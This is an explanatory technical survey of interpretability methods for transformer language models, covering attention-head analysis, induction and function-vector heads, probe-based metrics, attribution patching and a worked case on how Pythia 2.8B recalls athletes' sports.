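Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An analysis that treats the attention pattern as fixed can show only that the model attended to "Sally". Splitting the attention score into contributions from features suggests that it did so because the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only in those heads' key computation.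 The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

They had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, so self-repair can affect attention patterns as well as logits.

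Two separate feature matches can contribute to the same attention score. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Independently, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak. A patch that removes one pair might leave the attention weight almost unchanged if the other pair keeps it saturated, but splitting the score by feature pair would still show both.

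Kamath and colleagues also checked some of their explanations against both attention and output. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend more from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits the fruit, and others do so when it doesn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side shifted the attention of both groups in the expected directions and changed the answer to "No".

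The method depends on good sparse features, and reconstruction errors sometimes hide the source of a signal. A 2026 alternative, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few low-dimensional parts, some of which correspond to categories of meaning.

More basically, the score for one token doesn't explain why the head ignored the others. The split gives terms for every position, including negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues still had to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads work largely by reducing attention to "John", so analyzing only the score for "Mary" could miss them. Splitting the gap between the two names' scores into terms would include them.

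## Heads chosen by attention and heads chosen by effect

Attention weights are easy to record, so researchers often choose which heads to study by where the heads attend. They can also use patching or ablation to choose heads by their effect on the model's output. Rankings from the two methods can differ a lot, partly because a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

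### Weight and contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as a sum over the positions j that it attends to:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

One proposed measure of a token's contribution is the length of its weighted vector, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, where α_ij is the attention weight, x_j is the head's input at position j, and f is the OV map plus a constant term. If f(x_j) is close to zero, the token contributes almost nothing, however much attention it gets.

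In this invented example, a model is completing the sentence about Mary and John at the store, and one of its heads puts most of its attention on the first token of the text. The last column gives the projection of each weighted vector onto the direction that raises "Mary" relative to "John". That direction has length 1, and the example ignores the final normalisation.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Weighted length | Contribution to the logit difference |
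|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.085 | 0 |
| "store" | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Mary" | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The weight, the weighted length and the logit difference each rank a different token highest. The weighted length measures how much each token adds to the head's output, but not whether this helps produce the correct answer. It also hides cancellation, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out when added.

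Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure on BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give a large share of their attention to the separator token between two passages, although changing those weights barely affected the predictions. Across 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights on the separator but small weighted lengths. The separator's weight and the length of its f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two factors largely cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. The experiment doesn't test whether GPT-style models use the first token in a similar way, though they may.

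They also tested both measures against human annotations of which German and English words correspond. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight, or to the one with the greatest weighted length. In the model's best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted lengths. The improvement is moderate, so the weights were already a reasonable guide there.

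### The dispute of 2019

Before this work, researchers had argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer. They found that the weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of each word's importance, such as gradients, and that very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction.

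Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative attention weights were constructed separately for each input, so a trained model might never produce them. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, then gave a simpler classifier either the original weights or the alternative ones. The classifier generally did better with the original weights. Alternative weights can therefore exist even when the original ones carry information about the task.

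In circuit research the question is narrower, namely whether one particular head matters to one task, and patching or ablation can test it directly.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known heads defined by their attention. If a text contains "green lizard" and later "green", an induction head attends from the second "green" to "lizard" and raises the logit of "lizard". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "lizard" records that "green" came before. The induction head's query from the second "green" then matches that record.

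Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure the attention part of this behaviour with a prefix-matching score:

1. Generate a sequence of 25 random tokens and repeat it four times.
2. Run the model on the result and record a head's attention weights.
3. For each repeated token, take the attention that the head gives to whatever followed that token in the earlier repeats, and average over the sequence.

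Because the tokens are random, the head can't find the right one by guessing what usually comes next in English.

Their definition also requires copying, meaning that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, this condition excludes a few heads that have high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend where an induction head would, but mostly raise the logits of other tokens.

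Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's prediction error, or loss, is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models, which can't form the two-step circuit. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key also included part of the previous token's key, in-context learning did appear in a one-layer model.

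Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time in small models. In models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all the token-loss difference. The team ran no such ablations on its larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and rates the evidence that induction heads account for most of the difference there as medium and correlational. The ablations also kept later heads' attention patterns fixed, so the results exclude any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend.

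Part of the case for large models is that some induction heads do more than copy. One head with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 also handled a made-up classification task, with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. This attention pattern makes a wider role plausible, but it isn't a causal test.

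A comment published with the paper includes a more direct test of whether the attention pattern describes what an induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing the head's attention scores in two-layer models with a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head, and adding matches on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple description is therefore mostly right for those small models, and the rest of the head's effect comes from attention that the rule leaves out.

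### Heads chosen by their effect on a task

A few-shot prompt gives a model several examples of a task and then a new question, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short" followed by "big:". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about which task the model is doing. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

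This score doesn't use attention weights. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448 and added up their average outputs for a task to get what they call a function vector. When the prompt contained no examples, adding this vector to the residual stream at layer 9 raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions that the model got right when given ten examples.

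On few-shot prompts, these ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which resembles prefix matching. Todd and colleagues found that not all ten showed prefix matching on other text with repeated tokens. A researcher who looked only at the few-shot prompts could therefore mistake them all for induction heads, and screening heads by prefix-matching score could miss some of those that matter most to the task.

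### Comparing the two rankings

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two ways of choosing heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2, and the last was Llama 2. To rank heads by attention, they used random sequences of 50 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself:

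induction score = Σ_i a(r′_i → r_{i+1})

Here r′_i is the i-th token of the copy, and a is the head's attention weight from that token to the token that followed its original occurrence. They normalised the score to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it over 1,000 sequences. They ranked heads by effect using the score of Todd and colleagues, and they call the top heads in this ranking function-vector heads.

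The top 2% of heads in the two rankings did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting from the top of one ranking, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. They measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to choose the heads. Ablating function-vector heads did more damage than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models, but ablating induction heads still did more than ablating random ones.

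That second effect could have come from heads that belong to both groups. As a control, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations of induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model.

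This is good evidence that a head's attention on repeated random tokens is a poor guide to its importance for few-shot tasks in larger models. But it isn't quite a fair comparison of attention and effect in general, because the function-vector score comes from few-shot prompts while the induction score comes from random text. A closer comparison would rank heads by their attention to the example answers in few-shot prompts.

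The control is also incomplete. A head at the 95th percentile for induction falls outside the top 2%, so it still counts as a function-vector head without strong induction. This may not matter much, because most heads score low on both measures and a high percentile can correspond to little induction. As with any ablation, other heads may have compensated when the induction heads were removed.

### Few-shot accuracy or token loss

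The result changes if the metric is the token-loss difference, which Yin and Steinhardt measured on 10,000 ordinary texts with the same controls.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | Little more damage than random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | More affected, in models above 345 million parameters |
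| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Substantial damage | Less affected, though the gap narrows in larger models |

The heads a researcher identifies as important depend on which of two output metrics they use, even though both metrics have been called in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues.

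A likely explanation is that ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and induction heads help predict these repetitions. Olsson and colleagues found that, in a passage from *Harry Potter*, most of the changes in prediction during the early burst of learning were at repeated tokens. Few-shot tasks usually require an answer that hasn't appeared in the prompt, so copying an earlier token isn't enough.

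The token-loss difference is also a flawed measure of ability, because it can increase when a model gets worse. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads made the difference larger. They think removing these heads damages predictions that don't depend on context, which leaves more for the context to improve.

The two studies partly disagree even on this metric. In the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing either kind of head changed the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found large effects in their small models. The studies used different models and ablation methods, so it is hard to tell which caused the disagreement.

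### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the heads that became induction heads had earlier been strong function-vector heads.

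Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex one. Or the heads may still do induction alongside other work, which makes their attention patterns more varied and lowers their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first interpretation, because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of damage. But it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A better test would be to prevent induction heads from forming during training and check whether function-vector heads still appear. In the meantime, it is risky to assume that a label based on a head's attention at one training checkpoint still applies at another.

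### Choosing reasoning steps by attention

Researchers have since used attention to find important sentences as well as important heads. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. They used 20 solutions to ten maths problems, which averaged 144 sentences per solution.

For each head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. They then used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest, to find "receiver heads", which concentrate this attention on a few sentences. Heads that scored high on one half of the problems tended to score high on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The top 16 receiver heads also mostly attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs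 of heads. But randomly selected heads reached 0.45, so much of that agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

To test whether the model depends on these sentences, Bogdan and colleagues had it continue its solution 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, and measured how much the later text changed. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. Attention scores can therefore suggest which sentences to test, but they are too weakly related to the effects to replace the test.

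Ablating the receiver heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than ablating random heads. This is better evidence that the heads matter, though it doesn't show that they matter because of the particular sentences they attend to.

In a separate experiment, they blocked all heads' attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. These effects had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention aims to measure only a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes indirect effects.

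As with induction heads, the choice of output metric changed which sentences looked important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations changed the answer most. When they let it continue from each point, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects. A necessary calculation may have little effect in the second test because the model would have done it anyway once it had a plan. Receiver heads attend mostly to sentences about planning, doubt and checking, so their attention fits the second metric better.

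### Heads for recall and reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (October 2025) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues compared activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, using measures such as how widely each head spreads its attention. They classified 239 heads as specialised for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 as mixed, together 74% of the model's heads.

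They then disabled the components that they had linked to each task:

| Components disabled | Recall accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

The pattern is consistent with the two abilities using partly separate components. But a 15% drop on 30 prompts is at most four or five questions. The interventions also covered layers, heads and neurons, so the result doesn't show whether the heads were well chosen.

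The recall and reasoning prompts differ in more than the ability they are supposed to test. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt is much longer and contains its own answer, so a head could behave differently on it without being specialised for reasoning.

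The claim that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning is also shaky. The cross-validated results classify layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialised for reasoning, and layers as late as 19 and 25 as specialised for recall. The abstract reports the same pattern in the LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the experiments described use only the Qwen model, and Fartale and colleagues list the other two families as future work. A more informative experiment would ablate only the 239 recall heads, compare the effect with that of ablating an equal number of random heads from the same layers, and use many more prompts of matched length.

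## Projection onto a probe as the metric

A head's attention to a token shows where the head takes information from. To measure whether the residual stream contains a particular piece of information, a researcher can project it onto a probe's direction. For a direction w and the residual stream x at one layer and token position,

probe score = w · (x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of x over a set of prompts, at the same layer and position. Take a probe for landmarks in Italy as opposed to France. At the last token of "The Colosseum", a positive score means that the activation lies further towards Italy than the average landmark's does.

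Scores from different models aren't comparable. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report an average toxicity score of 102.52 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, and they attribute the gap to scale.

The logit difference has almost the same form. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write it as

logit(y) − logit(y′) = w · x / ρ, with w = γ ⊙ (u_y − u_y′)

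Here x is the final residual stream and u_y is the unembedding vector of token y. The final normalisation divides x by ρ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight from γ. The logit difference is therefore an uncentred probe score at the last layer, divided by ρ, and its direction comes from the unembedding matrix. An internal probe is applied to the stream at an earlier point, and the researcher has to choose its direction.

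### Splitting the score

Because the residual stream is a sum, the score splits into one contribution per component:

w · (x − x̄) = Σ_k w · (c_k − c̄_k)

Here c_k is the output of component k at that position, c̄_k is its average, and the token embedding counts as a component. The split is exact if the probe reads the stream before any normalisation. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits the logits in the corresponding way, then further into contributions from single neurons and from each token that a head attends to. A probe score can be split just as finely.

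In this invented example, the residual stream has two entries, w is (0.8, 0.6), and three MLP layers are the only components whose outputs differ from their averages.

| Component | Output minus average | Contribution to the score | Contribution after patching MLP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| MLP 2 | (3, −4) | 0 | 0 |
| MLP 3 | (2, −1) | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Sum | (6, −3) | 3.0 | 0.5 |

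MLP 2 has the longest output but contributes nothing to the score, because its output is at right angles to w. But suppose MLP 2 identifies the landmark and MLP 3 uses this to write the country. Patching MLP 2 with its output from "The Louvre" then leaves its own contribution at 0 but changes MLP 3's from 1.0 to −1.5. The patch lowers the score by 2.5, but the split attributes none of this drop to MLP 2.

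Gao and Gao found a milder version of this at the output, in models that label sentences by following examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, "reader" heads in layers 21–29 collect the right label, and later layers turn it into logits. When they flipped the class of a sentence, the logit difference moved by −1.33, of which the readers directly contributed −0.36, or about a quarter. In a separate experiment on other prompts, patching the outputs of twenty readers accounted for about 60% of the change. A probe for the label right after layer 29 would exclude the later layers, so the readers' contribution would be counted as direct.

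A component's contribution can also be misleading when later components erase it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six heads in layer 2 remove about 90% of what one head in layer 0 writes. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But it favoured "bottom" about as much when the researchers gave it input from unrelated text. Subtracting the head's average output would remove a constant contribution like this one, but not an erased contribution that varies with the prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend also using activation patching, which captures indirect effects as well.

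Normalisation causes a different problem, because the probe is applied to the raw residual stream while the next layer receives a normalised version. If a patch doubled the residual vector x, the projection w · x would double, but the next layer's input would stay the same. The researcher can check for this by also computing the score from the normalised stream.

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) try to recover indirect effects from projections alone. For each later head, they find the residual-stream directions that its queries, keys and values respond to. They then split the stream along those directions as well, and pass credit backwards from layer to layer. The procedure ignores normalisation. It also ignores indirect effects from earlier token positions, so on the indirect-object task it would miss the heads that act at the second "John".

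### Three ways to choose the direction

| Method | Data needed | Risk of overfitting | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Labelled activations | High when there are few examples | The activation is on the positive side of a boundary that separates the labels |
| Difference of class means | Labelled activations | Lower | The activation differs from the average in the same way as the positive class does |
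| Mechanistic probe | None for the direction, unlabelled prompts for the average | Low, unless the researcher searches many heads | A particular head would raise the answer's logit if it attended here |

Logistic regression chooses the w and threshold that make the observed labels most probable, but it can overfit badly. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, trained such probes on 130 generated samples to study how models distinguish "so he was able" from "yet he was unable". The residual stream of one of their models, Llama 3 8B, has 4,096 entries. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on new sentences is evidence that it has learned the distinction.

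The difference of means is the average activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class. Computing it involves no search for the best boundary, so it is less likely to fit noise. Palit and colleagues prefer it because earlier work found such directions more causally involved in a model's output than those from logistic regression.

The two methods can give different directions even with unlimited data. Suppose true statements raise the first entry of the residual stream, and longer sentences raise the first two entries equally. If both classes have the same mix of lengths, the difference of means points along the first entry alone, so its score varies with length. Logistic regression can subtract the second entry from the first, which cancels the effect of length and classifies more accurately. But a component that only writes sentence length to the second entry then contributes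 to the truth score, so the more accurate probe can be a worse guide to which components compute the property. Patching between prompts of equal length avoids the problem here.

A reported accuracy may also be for a different direction than the one used as the metric. Palit and colleagues trace circuits with the raw difference of means as the target, but measure accuracy with a version corrected for correlations within each class. Their 90.0% accuracy for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B therefore doesn't show how well the traced direction separates toxic sentences from others.

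A mechanistic probe comes from the weights of an attention head. If a head gives position j an attention weight of α, it writes α x W_V W_O, where x is its input at j and W_V W_O is its OV map. Multiplying this by an unembedding vector gives the head's direct contribution to the logit of token y:

α x W_V W_O u_y = α (x · w_y), with w_y = W_V W_O u_y

If the normalisation factors are treated as constants, the probe direction for two possible answers is w_y − w_y′. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this construction in its 2023 study of athletes' sports. The team argues that such a mechanistic probe is harder to overfit, has a clear meaning in terms of the circuit, and doesn't use up labelled examples. But it used trained probes for much of the project because they are faster to set up.

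A mechanistic probe can still overfit if the researcher tries every head and keeps the most accurate. Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 heads. If they all had chance accuracy on 20 prompts with two possible answers, we would expect about one to get at least 17 right. Google DeepMind's team suggests first narrowing the search to heads with a direct effect on the logits, which also provides evidence that the model uses those heads. High accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model uses a head, especially if the probed property is the identity of the input token, because many heads copy whatever they attend to.

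### Layer, position and contrast

A probe can be most accurate at a layer after the one that computes the property, because the residual stream retains what earlier layers wrote. Palit and colleagues therefore pick the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, provided accuracy there is close to its peak. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B this is layer 22, even though probes can already detect toxicity in early layers.

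It isn't clear that layer 22 is where the model constructs its representation of toxicity. Activations often grow with depth, which can raise the score without adding any information. Dividing the gap between the classes by the spread within them would help distinguish this growth from added information. The rule can also pick a layer where the probe does little better than guessing. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, it picks layer 1, where the probe is 55.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

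The best layer to probe depends on the token position. Bhattacharyya and Wein patched attention outputs between sentences with "so" and sentences with "yet". Patches at the conjunction changed the answer in early to middle layers, while patches at the last token changed it in later middle layers. A probe at the last token in an early layer could therefore miss information already present at the conjunction. A fixed position can also miss information when names vary in length. Google DeepMind's team suspects that a model can sometimes identify a person before the last token of a long name, which would put some of the information at an earlier token.

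The two classes that a probe contrasts determine which components the metric can detect. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with two heads. One head writes mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, which raises both logits, and the other writes mostly along their difference. A probe for one name against the other would largely miss the first head, even though that head helps the model predict a name rather than another word. For the Colosseum, a probe for Italy against France finds the components that select the country, while a probe for landmark against person finds those that identify it as a landmark.

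The classes in a labelled dataset often differ in more than the intended property. Palit and colleagues built a reasoning probe by contrasting questions that require several facts with questions that require one. A sparse feature that responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in their circuits for 71 of the reasoning prompts and none of the others, so the probe may partly detect questions that offer two options. Their toxicity data provides a better contrast because it pairs each toxic sentence with a rewritten version on the same topic.

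### Centring and thresholds

Centring doesn't change the measured effect of a patch, since x̄ cancels when we subtract the unpatched score from the patched one, but it does affect the sign of a single score. Palit and colleagues found an average reasoning score of −21.44 on their test prompts, and they take this to mean that the probe detects the absence of reasoning. We can't conclude this from the score alone, because their formula doesn't subtract the mean and the average activation may also have a large negative projection.

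Centring also changes which components look important. Bhattacharyya and Wein projected the output of each attention layer in Llama 3 8B onto the direction that raises "able" relative to "unable". The outputs of several layers, including 2, 3 and 8, tended to point towards "unable" whichever answer was right. Subtracting each layer's average removes such a constant bias, which helps identify what distinguishes the prompts but hides part of the reason for the model's overall preference.

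A researcher who applies a mechanistic probe at an earlier layer than its head should take the average x̄ from that earlier layer. Google DeepMind's team points out that this is equivalent to mean-ablating every component between the two layers. Adding the average outputs of those components to x changes x and x̄ by the same amount, so the change cancels in the score.

The remaining choice is whether to use the probe's score or its classification accuracy. In the earlier example with three MLP layers and a threshold of 0, removing MLP 1's contribution lowers the score from 3.0 to 1.0, but the probe still classifies the landmark correctly. The continuous score is therefore usually better for finding components, as with output metrics. Accuracy is more useful for finding where the model first has enough information to answer. Google DeepMind's team chose accuracy because later heads mostly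 seemed to amplify an answer already present, which changes the score but not the classification.

### Neurons and sparse features as metrics

The activation of a single neuron is also a projection, followed by a non-linear function φ:

neuron activation = φ(k · x_norm + b)

Here x_norm is the layer's normalised input, and k and b are the neuron's learned input weights and bias. The direction k comes from the model, so the researcher doesn't need labels but does have to find out what the neuron responds to. If φ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, an inactive neuron gives a score of 0 and a gradient of 0, however close it is to activating. The value before φ avoids this problem, and it can be split into contributions from earlier components if the normalisation factor is held fixed. The rest of the model receives the value after φ.

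A sparse feature works similarly but has two directions. The encoder direction determines how active the feature is, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstructed activation. To find what activates a feature, a researcher should split its input along the encoder direction. Training the sparse autoencoder or transcoder requires many activations but no labels. Because each feature is inactive on most inputs, the experiment also needs prompts on which the chosen feature is active.

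A feature's description may be wrong or too narrow. In Palit and colleagues' sentiment circuits, the most informative feature was present on 87 of 100 prompts and was almost equally active on positive and negative ones, so it would make a poor metric for sentiment. Another feature was active on positive superlatives, but also on the same words in proper names. Before being used as a metric, a feature is worth testing on prompts where its description predicts no activity.

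### Patching and attributing towards a score

To patch towards a probe score, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the contrast, layer and position, and obtain w. If w comes from labelled data, keep the prompts for patching out of the training set.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the property and have the same number of tokens, such as two landmarks in different countries.
3. Run both prompts and record their scores, s_clean and s_corrupted. If the scores barely differ, choose another probe or another pair.
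4. Run the clean prompt again with one earlier component's output from the corrupted run. Stop at the probe's layer and record s_patched.
5. Compute (s_patched − s_clean) / (s_corrupted − s_clean). A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it accounts for the whole gap.
6. Repeat this for the other earlier components and average over the pairs. Then run the patches with the largest effects through to the output.

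The last step matters because the projection can change as predicted when the output does not. Gao and Gao fitted a direction that indicates whether any label in the prompt has repeated, then ablated sixteen heads that detect repetition. In Qwen3-4B, on prompts with repeated labels, the projection fell from 18 to 13 and the logit difference fell by 0.28. In SmolLM3-3B, the projection also moved as predicted, but the logit difference rose. They attribute this to other information that the same heads carry.

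Attribution patching speeds up the search by replacing the runs in step 4 with a linear estimate based on the gradient of the score. The gradient with respect to x is w, so the estimate is exact for what a component writes directly into the probed position. Errors come only from indirect effects through the layers between the component and the probe. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a refinement that averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the clean and corrupted inputs, so the estimate depends less on the slope at the starting point.

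Palit and colleagues trace sparse features towards a probe direction instead of a logit, treating attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP non-linearities as constants. This gives a graph of simple linear paths, but it leaves out any feature that affects the score by changing where a head attends.

*finding features causally upstream of refusal* applies attribution to a chat model, Gemma-2-2b-it. The metric R is the projection of the last prompt token's activation at layer 15 onto a difference-of-means direction associated with refusing requests. To rank each sparse feature at layer 5, the researchers took the dot product of its decoder direction d_i with the gradient of R and summed over the prompt's tokens:

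ranking score = Σ_t d_i · ∇_t R

Here ∇_t R is the gradient of R with respect to the layer-5 activation at token t. This ranks features by how much adding them would increase R, even if they are inactive on the prompt. Multiplying each term by the feature's current activation would instead estimate how much the feature already contributes.

On a harmless prompt asking for a strategy for hugging someone, the top features included one for sexual content, and adding that feature to the prompt's activations made the model refuse. The top features also changed R more than randomly chosen ones did. But the researchers wrote their three prompts to be close to the border between compliance and refusal, and they don't expect the method to find equally interpretable features on prompts far from that border.

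## Worked case: which sport an athlete plays

Google DeepMind's mechanistic probe comes from *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a study that used internal metrics at almost every stage. The researchers wanted to explain how a language model stores facts about people, down to single neurons if possible, and they narrowed the question to which sport an athlete plays. They isolated a small part of the model that looks up the sport, but they couldn't explain how the neurons in that part do it.

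A model usually can't tell an athlete's sport from one token of the name. "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" both played basketball, but that is no reason to think a "Michael Duncan" did, so the model has to respond to the combination of tokens. The researchers expected it to do this in superposition, representing more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Most earlier circuit work had relied on a few components accounting for most of a model's behavior, and they wanted a case where that isn't true.

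### The prompts and the athletes

They chose Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, because it was the smallest one that could do the task for many athletes. Each prompt started with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and continued with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example line improved the model's performance considerably. Without it, the model often put a lot of probability on "his" or "her". The athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, so an example about golf didn't favour any of the three answers.

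The researchers started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The full model therefore scores 100% on these prompts, since a token with more than half the probability always ranks first.

This filter probably introduced some bias. If the model had no information about 1,000 of the athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, about 333 answers would be right, and selecting for correct answers alone would keep them all. The 50% threshold reduces the problem, because the model should rarely assign that much probability to a guess. But a confident guess based on a familiar surname could still pass. For such an athlete, the experiments would trace an association with part of the name, not stored information about the person.

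Because the filter removes athletes that the model gets wrong, it also makes it impossible to tell whether an accurate probe is tracking the true sport or the model's answer. The two are always the same for the remaining athletes.

### From the output to one head

Google DeepMind's team began the search with an output metric. For each attention head and MLP layer, they replaced its output at the final token of the prompt with its output from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport. For a prompt about Tim Duncan, the replacement might come from one about George Brett, who played baseball. The team let the change reach only the unembedding, so they measured the component's direct effect on the logit difference between the two athletes' sports.

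Only a few components had a meaningful direct effect. Among the heads, head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20) had the largest, followed by L21H9. Since these effects don't depend on any later layer, the heads must already write the sport in a form the unembedding can use. Later MLP layers also had noticeable total effects, so the model does process the answer further, but the signal is usable without this processing.

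The team then used attention patterns to find where the heads get the sport from. From the final token, the six heads with the largest direct effects attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise, they usually attended to the start of the text or to the line break, where heads often seem to attend when they are contributing nothing. Some also gave a non-trivial share of their attention to "plays", "sport" or "golf". The attention pattern suggests that the sport is already present at the end of the name.

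Some of these heads matter only for certain athletes. L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some of the baseball players. An average over all 1,500 athletes would understate how important both heads are for those players. The team didn't investigate what distinguishes the athletes for whom a head matters.

The next experiment traced what the six heads read at the end of the name. For each head, the team changed one earlier component's output at that position and let the change reach the logits only through the head's OV map. For the second to sixth heads, a large part of the effect came from L16H20. At the last name token, this head also typically attends to that same token and writes the sport back into the residual stream, where later heads read it. L16H20 therefore contributes both by copying the sport directly to the final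 token and by strengthening the signal that other heads copy. Measuring only direct effects on the logits would have suggested that the six heads read the same fact independently.

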